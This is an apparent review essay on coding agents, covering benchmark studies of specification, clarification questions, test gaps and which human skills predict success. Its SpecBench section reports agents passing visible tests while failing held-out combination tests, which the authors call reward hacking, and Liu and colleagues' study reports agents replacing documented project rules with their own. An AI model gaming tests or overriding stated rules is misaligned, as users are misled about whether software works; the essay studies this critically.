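For *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Chris Lattner read the compiler's code and its history. Lattner started LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components. He found that one of the first changes had laid out the basic architecture almost in a single step. It was the classic design, with separate stages and good design documents for each main part. He compared the result to what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project. He was impressed that the agents had kept a whole system coherent, which earlier tools couldn't do.

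Lattner was less impressed by the choices that had no obvious example to follow. Several seemed to him aimed at passing the tests instead of building something general, and he expected the compiler to handle programs unlike its tests poorly. Users' bug reports seemed to confirm this. He also saw "nothing novel" in the design. Claude had learned from the code of LLVM and GCC, and he thought it had in effect translated large parts of them into Rust. He didn't hold this against the agents, since he had learned from GCC himself.

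He concludes that AI has automated implementation, so design matters more. But he also found that the agents did some of the design well. They divided a compiler into stages, which textbooks and existing compilers show how to do. He doubts that they can invent a new division, or find a good general one where they have no example to follow. Most commercial software doesn't need an invention. The library's reminder program resembles thousands of others, and an agent could copy a sensible structure from any of them. But a compiler is an especially favourable case, because after decades of argument people largely agree on how to divide one. A hospital's rota system or an insurer's claims system has no such agreed design, and its structure depends on the habits of one institution.

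### Tests in place of a specification

MirrorCode and the C compiler both relied on large sets of tests. In MirrorCode, the agent could also run the original program to find out anything the tests left out. Developers who give work to an agent usually have no original to run. They write a description and some tests, and when the agent produces more code than they can read, they judge it by whether the tests pass.

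*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far this judgement can be wrong. It asks agents to build 30 programs, from a reader for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). For each program, the agent gets a specification in ordinary language, some starter code and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. The held-out tests check combinations of the same features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows by a column. A held-out test would join two tables and group the result. The specification already requires the features to work together, so a program that satisfied it would pass both sets.

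For each program they calculated a gap,

Δ = s_visible − s_held-out,

where each s is the share of tests that the program passes. Every frontier agent came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, so those tests barely distinguished good programs from bad ones. The held-out scores varied widely. With Claude Code running Opus 4.6, the average gap was between 43 and 48 percentage points, depending on how the agent searched for improvements.

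The gap grew with the size of the program. Zhao and colleagues focused on the gap that only one run in ten exceeds, which rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference version, or about 8 points for each doubling. The worst gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000 lines, meaning that a program passed every visible test and no held-out one. The relationship is loose (R² = 0.21). Some small programs were hard, and some large ones divided neatly into independent parts.

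Their explanation is that the number of possible interactions between features grows much faster than the number of features. A program with 30 features needs 30 tests to check each one alone, but it has 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs of features. A program with 300 features has 44,850 pairs, not counting larger combinations. A developer who writes one test for each feature therefore checks a smaller share of what the specification requires as the program grows.

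Hillel Wayne describes a specification as the set of programs that satisfy it. In that sense the visible tests are also a specification, but a much weaker one than the written description, because many more programs satisfy them. The agents had both, but they could run the tests after every change and get a score, while the requirement that features work together was only stated in words. An agent that keeps improving its score will end up with a program that passes the tests, but the score doesn't push it to meet the rest of the description.

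Zhao and colleagues call the gap reward hacking, meaning that an agent raises a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. They found that deliberate cheating was rare and that far more of the failures came from poor decomposition. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. The agent had written a separate piece of code for each kind of request (joining tables, grouping rows, filtering groups), and each piece worked alone. When a request joined two tables and then grouped the result by a column from the second, the grouping code couldn't find the column, because the program had no common way of keeping track of columns. By Parnas's criterion, the decision about how to look up a column belongs in one module that all the others call, but the agent had in effect divided the program according to its tests.

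To close the gap, Zhao and colleagues also showed the agent tests of combinations for some of the programs, with mixed results. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database, but rose by 25 points for a C compiler, as the agent struggled to satisfy more tests that required different changes to the same code. It hardly changed for several other programs. More tests seem to help when the agent could have built the right thing but couldn't tell that its program was wrong, and to do little when the design is beyond its ability. Giving the agent more time to search didn't reliably close the gap either.

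Stronger models had smaller gaps, though even the strongest still had one. This trend probably matters more for the future than the average gap, since Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex, the main models in the experiments, are no longer near the frontier. Large programs will presumably keep having larger gaps than small ones, for the reason given earlier about combinations, but the size at which the gap becomes serious should keep rising.

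Zhao and colleagues ran their C compiler tests on Carlini's compiler, which had been tested far more heavily during development than the compilers agents built within the benchmark. It passed 97.8% of the single-feature tests and 83.3% of the held-out tests, a gap of 14.5 points, though 150 of the 299 held-out tests came from a GCC test suite that its agents had already worked against. The median gap for agents that built a C compiler within the benchmark was 55 points. Those agents had 46 visible tests and typically worked for a few hours, while Carlini's had a suite of more than 900 programs, many other tests and two weeks.

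The compiler passed over 97% of the combination tests that used valid programs, and nearly all its failures were on invalid ones. A C compiler has to reject a program that gives three numbers to a function that takes two, or that defines the same variable twice in one place. GCC rejects such programs, but Carlini's compiler accepted them, a problem that 61 short tests were enough to expose. The suite the agents had worked against contains only valid programs, so a compiler that never rejects anything can pass all of it. The rules for rejecting invalid programs are in the C standard, which the models must have seen many times in training, but in nearly 2,000 sessions the agents had not made the compiler enforce them.

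## Can models find out and write down what the user wants?

Few users give an agent a specification as complete as the C standard. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, had annotators read 100 real conversations between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the user's first message left out a requirement that later turned out to be necessary. The agent can then search the project for what is missing, ask the user, or guess.

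If agents searched for information and asked questions as well as a good developer does, they would do much of the work that people call specifying. Researchers have tested this ability mostly by removing information from clear tasks and observing what agents do.

### Bug reports with the details removed

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) started with the 500 issues (bug reports and feature requests) in SWE-bench Verified, the part of SWE-bench that human reviewers had checked for clarity. OpenAI's GPT-4o summarized each issue briefly, keeping its technical terms but leaving out the details an agent would need. One summary described a method failing on a certain kind of input but didn't name the method. Another copy of GPT-4o played the user. It answered questions using only the complete issue and a list of the files to change, and if the answer wasn't there, it replied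 that it didn't have the information.

The experiments tested whether agents notice that something is missing, ask for it, and use the answer. To test the use of answers, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents the complete issue, the summary alone, or the summary with instructions to question the user. All six models solved more issues when they could ask than from the summary alone, by up to 74%. This is a relative gain, such as going from 23 issues solved in 100 to 40. The prompt told the agents that the user was holding back details, and without that hint they might never have asked. The figure therefore measures how much answers help an agent that knows it needs them.

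When given answers, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with complete issues. The figure was up to 80% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5, 59% for DeepSeek-V2 and 54% for Llama 3.1 70B.

To test whether agents notice missing information, Vijayvargiya and colleagues randomly gave each agent either a complete issue or a summary and let it decide whether to ask questions. The prompt encouraged questions mildly, moderately or strongly. An agent was right if it asked about a summary or didn't ask about a complete issue, so guessing would be right half the time.

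| Model | Right, neutral prompt | Right, moderate encouragement | Right, strong encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 57% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Under the neutral prompt, Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the summaries. Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question under any prompt, though it was about as good as Sonnet 4 at ordinary SWE-bench tasks. When encouraged to ask, Llama also asked about more than 90% of the complete issues. A model can evidently be good at coding without being good at noticing when information is missing.

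The models also differed in what they asked. The Claude Sonnet models usually read the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues forced Qwen to ask questions, it asked the user six on average, compared with four for Sonnet 4, and got about as much information. Some of its questions were about details that were in the code. Llama asked whether there were any known workarounds, which rarely produced anything useful.

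The summaries were vaguer than most vague issues in real projects, which tend to include an error message or some code. That should have made the gaps easier to notice, so the low scores are striking. But a question counted only if the agent asked it in its first three turns, which is unfair to agents that read for a long time before asking. The simulated user was also more patient than most real users.

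### Do newer models notice more?

Models can find out what the user wants when the request is simple. In an example from *ClarEval* (2026), a user asks for code to "organize" a list. CodeLlama-70B, an old model, sorted the list by ID without comment. GPT-5 Coder asked whether the user wanted the list sorted and, if so, in what order.

Longer tasks are harder because gaps appear along the way. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* from 300 tasks, half of them code changes and half database queries. People removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each. One query, for example, counts "quick" pit stops in motor races without defining quick. Reviewers rejected any gap that an agent could fill by searching or guessing. The agent could ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague answered only those about the gaps.

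When given all the information, the four models solved between 67% and 85% of the coding tasks in three attempts. When they had to decide what to ask, they solved between 1% and 9%, because they found only 24% to 36% of the gaps. The drop looks steep partly because an agent had to fill every gap to pass. If an agent finds each of four gaps independently with a probability of 0.35, it finds all four 1.5% of the time. With a probability of 0.8, it would still find all four just 41% of the time.

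Claude Opus 4.6 did better on database queries, where it found 61% of the gaps. It found 11% when it could read only the request, without access to the database. This is good evidence for Swartout and Balzer's view that people discover what a specification lacks by trying to implement it. It also counts against settling all the questions before work begins, as spec-driven tools often do.

Agents may notice more missing information than they act on. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) describes a system in which one agent looks for missing information while another writes the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system solved 69.4% of a set of underspecified issues, compared with 61.2% for a single agent running the same model. The paper's explanation is that developers have mostly optimised agents to work alone.

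Training also helps. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) reports a fine-tuned model that asked good questions 52% of the time, more than twice as often as ordinary code models. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a mid-sized model for finding gaps without asking needless questions. The model got better at both asking questions and finishing tasks, and what it learned on one kind of task carried over to the other.

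Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which questions are worth asking. They removed different kinds of information from issues, which cut an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%, and estimated how much each kind mattered. Error messages and similar details seemed to matter most, followed by guidance on how to make the fix and then descriptions of the expected behaviour, but the estimates were too uncertain to establish this order. If the order is right, an agent working from a bug report often lacks a fact about what went wrong, which is easier to supply than a decision about what should happen.

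They also found that a question is useful only if the user can answer it. A user can usually read out the web address in an error message, but can't describe the internal state of a cache. They used both findings to train a small model to write questions for a coding agent. The agent solved as many issues with this model's questions as with GPT-5's, and the user had to answer 3.0 questions per issue instead of 5.1.

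### Asking about a whole project

Agents can find out most of what a user wants and still build software that fails most of its tests. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on creating 480 software projects from short, vague requests. The requests averaged 276 tokens, while the complete requirements averaged 6,764. The agents could ask a simulated client 16 questions. GPT-5.5 recovered 74% of the hidden requirements and Claude Opus 4.8 recovered 70%, but their programs passed only 37% and 38% of the tests.

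On 50 of the smaller projects, Peng and colleagues gave the agents every recorded answer at the start. Four of the six models still did worse than with the complete requirements document, although the answers contained the same information in scattered form. So a good specification helps an agent partly by organising the requirements, which agents can't yet do reliably for themselves.

The results are better with newer models and more realistic clients. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks built from real freelance jobs on Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. An agent questions a simulated client until the agent is satisfied, then has to build the software without further help. A separate copy of the agent, starting from the same conversation, answers questions about what the client wants. In an invented example, a question about a booking system might be which cancellations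 qualify for a refund.

GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on these questions, and its software passed all the acceptance tests on 67% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5's figures were 84% and 63%. Across the nine models, those that understood the client better also built better software (a correlation of 0.89), though stronger models may be better at both. GPT-6 Astra might have a slight advantage because it identified the requirements from the original conversations between clients and freelancers. Two people checked the tasks for consistency.

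Li and colleagues instructed the agents to clarify the request, so their results don't show whether GPT-6 Astra would notice a gap unprompted. The most recent evidence on that comes from slightly older models. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.5 short programming tasks with details missing and let it choose between asking questions and writing code. It asked only 15% of the questions the benchmark listed as necessary. The true rate is probably higher, because GPT-5.5 ran at a low reasoning setting and got no credit for sensible questions that weren't on the list.

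Agents have clearly become better at asking questions when told to, and at using the answers. They have also become better at noticing gaps in simple requests, but models up to GPT-5.5 were still poor at noticing them in anything longer. This weakness looks fixable, because simple changes to training and setup have already helped a lot. Users can already avoid much of the problem by adding "ask me about anything unclear" to the request.

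### From a test to a proof

Once somebody knows what the user wants, it helps to write it down in a form that a machine can check. Lahiri calls this intent formalization and orders the possible forms by how complete they are. Tests are the least complete, followed by contracts, which are conditions like the postconditions for removing duplicates. In a language such as Dafny, a contract can also include conditions that need a proof because no program could check them by running, such as that a property holds for all whole numbers. The most complete forms are specifications in small languages made for one kind of problem, from which a compiler can produce the program.

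The last form has already been used in practice. 3DGen uses agents to read the prose documents that define internet protocols and write specifications in a language for describing data formats. A compiler then turns these specifications into provably correct code for reading the data. The system has covered 20 standard formats. Here, as Gonzalez argued, a sufficiently detailed specification is a program, but a model can write it.

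Models are also fairly good at writing contracts. In research Lahiri took part in, models wrote postconditions from plain-language descriptions, and these caught one in eight of the real bugs in Defects4J, a collection from large Java projects. Daikon, an older tool that monitors a program as it runs and reports conditions that always seem to hold, had missed some of these bugs. Daikon relies only on what the program does, mistakes included, while a model can also use the description of what the program was supposed to do.

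A developer who relied on these postconditions would still miss seven out of eight bugs. But the postconditions took hardly any human effort to produce, and GPT-4's were much better than GPT-3.5's, so those from current models would probably catch more.

A class invariant is a condition that must hold for a whole data structure, no matter which function last changed it. For the library, one might be that no copy of a book is on loan to two people at once. According to Lahiri, one good invariant can replace hundreds of conditions on individual functions, so a person can realistically read and approve what a model has written.

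### When is a specification good enough?

A specification can fail by forbidding too much or too little. In Wayne's notation, P(S) is the set of programs that satisfy a specification S, and A is the set the user would accept. S is sound if it accepts every correct program (A ⊆ P(S)) and complete if it rejects every incorrect one (P(S) ⊆ A). Wayne called this kind of completeness sufficiency. If S is both sound and complete, the programs that satisfy it are exactly the ones the user would accept.

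Nobody can list all these programs, so Lahiri's method estimates both properties from a set of tests T. Each test consists of an input i and the correct output o. The specification counts as sound on T if it accepts o for every test. To measure completeness, the method changes each o into wrong outputs o′ and calculates

completeness = (wrong outputs that S rejects) / (all wrong outputs tried).

Suppose a function should return the elements that two lists have in common. A model wrote a specification for this in Dafny, and expert reviewers rated it "strong". In Python, it would look like this:

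```python
assert all(x in a and x in b for x in result)
assert len(result) == len(set(result))
```

The first line requires every element of the result to be in both lists, and the second forbids repeats. For the lists [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], the correct result is [2,3], which satisfies both lines, so the specification is sound on this test. Of four wrong results, it rejects [2,3,4], because 4 is not in the first list, and [2,2,3], because 2 is repeated. But it accepts [2] and the empty list, which has no elements that could break either rule, so its completeness on this test is 50%.

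The postconditions for removing duplicates needed a second line for the same reason. Here the missing condition is that every common element must appear in the result:

```python
assert all(x in result for x in a if x in b)
```

In the Dafny version, the fix was to change one symbol, from "if" to "if and only if". The automatic check found this fault and several others that the human reviewers had missed, including some caused by careless copying.

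If the method uses too few tests, a specification that forbids a correct but unusual result can look sound. The completeness check depends on whether the altered outputs resemble mistakes that people and models actually make. Someone also has to know the correct outputs, such as [2,3].

Another way to check a specification is to build a program from it. For ICAE-Bench, Peng and colleagues wrote a requirements document for each existing project and had Claude Opus 4.8 rebuild the project from the document. When the new program failed a test, they looked for a mistake in the test or an omission in the document, and repeated this until the tests and the document agreed. This worked because a correct program already existed. Someone who wants something new has no such program, which is probably why writing the specification was the bottleneck in SWE-Proof.

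### Asking with examples

TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to develop, gets the missing knowledge from the user in small pieces. It works as follows.

1. The user describes a function in ordinary language.
2. A model writes many candidate programs, and a set of possible tests.
3. TiCoder runs the candidates and looks for inputs on which they give different outputs.
4. It shows the user a test with one of those inputs and a proposed output, and the user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined".
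5. It discards the candidates that conflict with the answer, ranks the rest and picks the next test.

Suppose the request is to find the shared elements of two lists, and 6 of 16 candidate programs keep repeats. For [1,2,2] and [2,2,3], those six return [2,2] and the other ten return [2]. TiCoder asks whether [2,2] is right, the user says no, and TiCoder discards the six programs. The user doesn't have to read any code or raise the issue of repeats. A question about [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] would have removed few candidates, if any, because nearly all of them would return [2,3]. No yes-or-no question is guaranteed to remove more than half of the candidates, so finding the right one among 16 programs that all behave differently can take four questions or more.

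In a study, 15 professional developers correctly judged whether AI-written code was right 84% of the time with TiCoder, up from 40% without it. They also reported less mental effort, and most preferred working this way. They could keep the tests they had approved with the program to catch later mistakes.

The effect is large, but the study was small and used short, self-contained benchmark problems. Somebody else had already chosen the correct answers, so the developers didn't have to work out what they wanted. Code in real projects also changes files, sends messages and depends on other systems, which a yes-or-no question about one output can't easily capture. Lahiri adds that generating enough candidates becomes expensive for large pieces of code.

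TiCoder's greatest weakness is that it can only ask about differences between the programs it generates. A model asked to remove duplicates nearly always keeps one copy of each number. If all 16 candidates do that, TiCoder won't ask the exam office whether it wanted repeated numbers removed altogether. Generating many programs from one model shows where the model is unsure, which isn't necessarily where users want different things.

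Fang and colleagues' method, CONTRA, avoids this by starting from the question. A model first lists questions the request might have left open, with two plausible answers to each, and drops any that the request already settles. It then writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on the same inputs. The method keeps a question only if, for some input, at least two programs for one answer agree on an output and at least two for the other answer agree on a different output. Requiring agreement makes it less likely that a bug in one program causes the difference. With GPT-5.5, the method raised the share of necessary questions that the agent asked from 15% to 37%, but the share of its questions that were necessary fell from 59% to 50%.

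### Is the user the only judge?

Lahiri claims that only the user can say whether a specification is correct. This is true of choices on which sensible people differ, such as whether the library should write to a child or a parent. But many words mean the same thing to everyone. Nobody needs to ask the user to know that an empty list is the wrong answer to "find the common elements of these lists" when the lists have elements in common. A model can use these shared meanings to catch many bad specifications before the user sees them.

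Users can also approve a specification that doesn't match what they want. Expert reviewers rated the common-elements specification "strong", and a librarian who had to approve two lines of Dafny would do no better. TiCoder's questions are easier to answer because each concerns a single concrete case, but a user who approves five cases hasn't approved what the program does in any others.

Liu and colleagues add a harder case, in which users are wrong about what their own project needs. Suppose payments in an online shop keep timing out, and the owner asks an agent to add a module that retries them. The shop's records show that most of these payments actually went through and only the confirmation was lost. The owner would approve a specification for this module, but would regret it later because retrying those payments charges customers twice.

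In this case the records are a better guide to a correct specification than the owner is. Still, double charges are a fault only because the owner and customers object to them and the law forbids them. So users ultimately decide which results they want, but an agent that has read the records may know better which program will produce them. Users' judgement is most useful after they have seen what a program would do, and an agent can often predict that judgement.

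Requirements can also come from people other than the owner. The city's rules on emailing children apply to the library's program even if the librarians don't know about them.

### What to infer and what to ask

Some missing details are in the code, and strong models find them easily. In *Ambig-SWE*, agents could ask which files they had to change. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the issues when it had this information and 38% when it didn't, while the newer Sonnet 4 solved 67% and 61%. The smaller gap for Sonnet 4 may partly reflect which issues the models asked about, but it fits with models getting better at searching code. Other missing details are public conventions. Qwen 3 Coder correctly fixed a bug in how a program read two-digit years by using its knowledge of internet standards, although it may have remembered the fix.

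Records and test runs contain more evidence of what the user wants. In the conversations Liu and colleagues studied, 52% of the useful requirements that users added later could have been inferred from the project and what had already happened. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because the annotators already knew the requirements, which made the clues easier to see. Even so, an attentive colleague would have foreseen a large share of the requests that look like a user changing their mind.

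Agents don't yet use this evidence well. Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks, each with five requirements that an agent could discover from the code, the records or its own experiments. The opening request covered at most two of them. With complete instructions, the eight strongest models tested met all five requirements on 61% to 83% of the tasks. With the partial request, they did so on 3% to 28% at the first attempt and on 23% to 63% after three rounds of complaints from a simulated user.

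Liu and colleagues then examined 100 failures. In 25, the agent had replaced a documented project rule with its own. In 21, the problem appeared in the output of a test the agent ran, but the agent never fixed it. The models did much better on programming tasks than on research tasks, where a missing requirement causes no error and the agent has to find it by reading. Telling agents to treat the request as evidence of what the user wants, instead of carrying it out literally, improved every frontier model's score but left most of the gap.

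An agent could learn some of the rest from past choices. If the librarians have rejected three designs because the emails were too long, an agent with access to that history needn't ask about length. But agents usually lose this history at the end of a session, so they often have to ask again.

The rest has to come from a person. It includes arbitrary definitions, like the number of seconds that makes a pit stop quick, and facts recorded nowhere in the project, like the city's plan to merge its library with a neighbouring town's. It also includes choices between things the user values, such as fewer emails and fewer lost books. Sometimes the user hasn't made the choice yet, and the best an agent can do is show what each option leads to.

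An agent should ask when guessing would do more harm, on average, than asking. If p is the probability that the guess is wrong, C is the harm from a mistake and q is the burden of a question, it should ask when p × C > q. Suppose it is 90% sure what the librarians want, a mistake takes an hour to repair and a question takes them two minutes to answer. Guessing then leads to six minutes of repairs on average, so it should ask. If the question is about the width of a column and a mistake takes one minute to repair, guessing leads to six seconds of repairs on average, so it should guess. Sending 3,000 wrong emails or charging someone twice does so much harm that even a small chance of it justifies a question.

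The rule works only if the agent can estimate p reasonably well, and the failures to notice gaps suggest that agents often greatly underestimate it or never consider it. Reporting guesses afterwards is a partial remedy, because the user can correct a mistake without first answering a string of questions. Fang and colleagues built a plugin for Claude Code that lists the decisions in a program that the user should confirm.

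## Which human skills predict success with coding agents?

An agent's questions help only if someone can answer them. The librarians know which reminders annoy borrowers and why, though few have written code. If the skill of programming lies in specifying and an agent can write the code, the librarians should be able to build the reminder program about as well as a developer. They might even do better, because a developer would first have to learn the library's rules from them.

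Specifying that program takes at least three skills: domain knowledge, here of lending and borrowers; programming knowledge, meaning how programs work and how they go wrong; and clear expression, meaning describing what you want so that a stranger could act on it. The case for the librarians assumes that they can manage without programming knowledge.

### 400,000 sessions with Claude Code

The largest body of evidence is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). It analyses about 400,000 sessions that about 235,000 people held with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. To protect privacy, a model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rather than a researcher, read each conversation and answered a series of questions about it.

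To answer questions about who decided what, the model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and sorted them into planning (the goal, the general approach and when the work is finished) and execution (such as the choice of files, code and commands). On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. This looks like the division of labour that the old view predicts, though Claude made almost a third of the planning decisions. The figures don't show who could have made each decision.

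The model also guessed the user's occupation in about 70% of sessions, using clues such as file names and vocabulary. It had instructions not to treat coding as a sign of a software job, so a lawyer who builds a script to find missing contract clauses counts as a lawyer. It rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert and judged whether the user had achieved their goal. A "verified" success also required hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the request, or the user's confirmation.

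| Sessions | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Software occupations, sessions that produced code | 34% | 89% |
| Other occupations, sessions that produced code | 29% | 88% |
| Users rated novice | 15% | 77% |
| Users rated intermediate or higher | 28–33% | 91–92% |

The ten largest occupational groups all had success rates within seven percentage points of software workers', and managers did slightly better. Expertise made a bigger difference, but mostly at the bottom of the scale, so a working knowledge of the task seems to bring most of the benefit. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Anthropic concludes that knowing a domain well matters more than being able to write code.

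### What the expertise rating measures

That conclusion depends on how the model rated expertise. It based its ratings on how precisely users framed their directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant with no Python experience who can spell out the account reconciliation rules a script must follow and notices when it mishandles a month-end case. This accountant knows accounting, states the rules clearly and checks the result, and a single rating that combines these can't show which of them helped.

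The rating can also reflect programming knowledge, because it measures expertise at the task. A senior engineer asking a first question about Rust counts as a beginner, while somebody who knows web servers counts as an expert when repairing one. More than half of the sessions consisted of writing, fixing or testing code or directing other agents to do so, and in many of these the "domain experts" were presumably good programmers.

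Another problem is that the ratings of expertise and success come from the same conversation. If Claude misreads a request and the session fails, the request may look vaguer than it was. Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, value, month and subject, which removes some other distortions but not this one.

Such adjustments can change the results a great deal. Claude took about 12 actions on average after an expert's prompt and about five after a novice's, a ratio of 2.4. After Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the work, the month, the occupation and the model, each step up the expertise scale added 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 1.4 times as many (1.09⁴). Most of the original difference therefore seems to reflect what experts work on.

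The comparison of occupations doesn't depend on the expertise rating, but a job title is a poor measure of whether someone can code. Many physicists and financial analysts have written programs for years, and those who have are probably more likely than their colleagues to try Claude Code. Users also chose their own tasks, so a lawyer searching a folder of contracts and an engineer changing a payment system may succeed equally often because the lawyer's task is easier.

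Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits from the message that people in any job can use it. It also acknowledges that it can't see whether anyone used the code afterwards. Some faults that a programmer would notice, such as a security hole or a design that will be hard to change, don't show up in a conversation that ends with a satisfied user.

### Rainfall and calculators

Teachers of programming had asked much earlier whether beginners struggle more with the language or with planning. In the early 1980s, Elliot Soloway and his colleagues gave students what is now called the rainfall problem. As Seppälä, Ihantola and colleagues (2015), in *Do we know how difficult the Rainfall Problem is*, restate it, the program reads daily rainfall figures until it meets the number 99999, and then gives the average of the figures before it. The best-known version also tells students to ignore negative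 numbers. A solution in Python is short:

```python
def average_rainfall(readings):
    total = 0
    days = 0
    for reading in readings:
        if reading == 99999:
            break
        if reading >= 0:
            total += reading
            days += 1
    return total / days if days > 0 else None
```

In one of Soloway's experiments, 8 of 58 students in a first programming course (14%) solved the problem in Pascal. Researchers usually ignore syntax errors when grading this problem, so most failures had some other cause. Soloway's explanation was that experienced programmers remember ready-made plans for small goals, such as keeping a running total or stopping at a signal, while beginners know few such plans and have trouble combining them. A later experiment by de Raadt supports this. After an ordinary course, 1 of 42 students solved the problem, compared with 31% after a course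 that taught such plans explicitly.

The language still mattered somewhat. With a version of Pascal that had a more natural kind of loop, 24% of Soloway's first-course students succeeded. Results have also ranged from none of 149 students in a rushed exam to about half in a study of courses that stressed systematic design, depending on the wording, the time allowed and the grading. When Seppälä and colleagues tried the problem at three universities, about half the students or more solved it completely, and most of the others came close. Most of the remaining bugs were failures to handle invalid or missing input, such as a list with no rainfall figures.

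McCracken, Almstrum and colleagues (2001), in *A multi-national, multi-institutional study of assessment of programming skills*, found similar weaknesses on a larger task. They gave 216 students at four universities, who had taken one or two computing courses, up to an hour and a half to write a simple calculator. The average score was 22.9 out of 110. The hardest step seemed to be working out the problem from its description. But many programs also failed to compile because of syntax errors, and one student reported not knowing how to carry out their plan in Java.

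One version of the exercise used postfix notation, in which the operation follows the numbers, so that "3 4 +" means 3 + 4. McCracken and colleagues had expected this version to be the easiest, but it had the lowest average score. Several students lacked knowledge of even this simple domain, and said they needed time just to understand how a postfix calculator works.

These studies are good evidence that beginners find planning harder than syntax, but they are weaker evidence about specifying than people who cite them might think, because the teachers had already written the specification. The students struggled to turn a clear description into steps, which a coding agent can now do for them. Only the cases they forgot, such as the empty list, are part of the work that might still need a person, and a good model often covers those too.

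### What beginners leave out of a prompt

*Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had each completed one programming course. The students saw a function's name and a few examples of its inputs and correct outputs, and had to describe the function in words. A model then wrote the code from the description without seeing the examples, and the student could revise the prompt if the code failed.

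A student correctly explained how to calculate a grocery bill with sales tax by multiplying prices by quantities, adding them up and applying the tax. The program failed because the examples were rounded to two decimal places. The student added a sentence about rounding, and the next program passed.

For each problem, Lucchetti and colleagues listed the pieces of information, or clues, that a prompt needed. Students' final prompts succeeded 86% of the time when they contained every clue and 40% of the time when they lacked at least one. The 40% figure is inflated because it includes prompts that simply listed the answers to the examples.

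They also tested the popular explanation that beginners fail because they don't know the right technical words. They replaced the students' terms with other terms and had two newer models write the programs again. Some wrong words hurt the results, such as "print" for a function that should return a value, but correcting the students' vocabulary did not reliably improve them. Many students wrongly assumed that wording was the problem. Some got stuck in cycles where their revisions kept leading back to the same failures. Three-quarters of the revisions in these cycles only reworded the existing text, and 90% were made while a clue was missing.

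The students had the correct answers in front of them, so they knew the goal. They had trouble judging which details they had to specify and which they could leave out. That judgement seems to be partly programming knowledge, and it is different from writing well. It also depends on the model. The students used one that was already old in 2024, and a user today could paste in the examples and let an agent test its code against them.

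### When the code is hidden

*Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) is the best attempt to measure programming knowledge and clear expression separately. In the study, 100 university students in Zurich built small web applications by giving instructions to Claude Sonnet 4, without ever seeing the code. They could explore a finished application as much as they liked, and then had to reproduce it or add features to it. Each student also took a computer science test that didn't depend on any one programming language, a general reasoning test, and a writing test in which they explained a technical idea to a non-expert.

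Success at building the applications correlated with computer science scores at 0.39 and with writing scores at 0.29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The two skills were almost unrelated to each other (0.13), which makes it easier to tell their effects apart. Together they accounted for about 21% of the variation in success. Of that, 12.5 percentage points were unique to computer science and 5.9 to writing. When Thorgeirsson and colleagues controlled for general reasoning, the correlation with computer science remained, but the one with writing fell to 0.19 and might have been due to chance.

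Programming knowledge helped people who couldn't read or edit the program. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that computer science teaches people to divide problems and think in exact steps, or gives them useful vocabulary. The vocabulary explanation fits poorly with Lucchetti and colleagues' findings. The effect could also come from an unmeasured trait, such as patience with finicky details.

Clear writing seems to help as one would expect, by improving prompts. Students who wrote better also wrote better prompts, as rated by a grader who didn't know their other scores, and better prompts went with better applications. Thorgeirsson and colleagues had also predicted that writing would matter most for a deliberately meaningless application, whose purpose the model couldn't guess from its labels, but the results didn't show this.

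Nearly four-fifths of the variation remains unexplained, and everyone in the experiment had taken an introductory computer science course. The task also required almost no domain knowledge, because participants had a working meal planner on the screen and didn't have to decide what one should do.

### People who build software without coding

Surveys and case studies do include people who can't program. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who build software by describing it to a model, divided equally into non-developers, novices and professionals. The three groups had similar opinions of the code's quality and faults, but less experienced people more often asked the model to try again instead of debugging, and had more trouble understanding the code when an error appeared. About 45% of the professionals said they always check the code before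 using it, and the only people who said they never check it were non-developers.

Fawzy and colleagues conclude that AI coding tools have spread the ability to make software more widely than the ability to evaluate it. Their evidence is self-reported, and professionals may exaggerate how often they check. But the pattern fits an anecdote in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) about a user who pasted 31 error messages in a row into the chat without trying to understand any of them.

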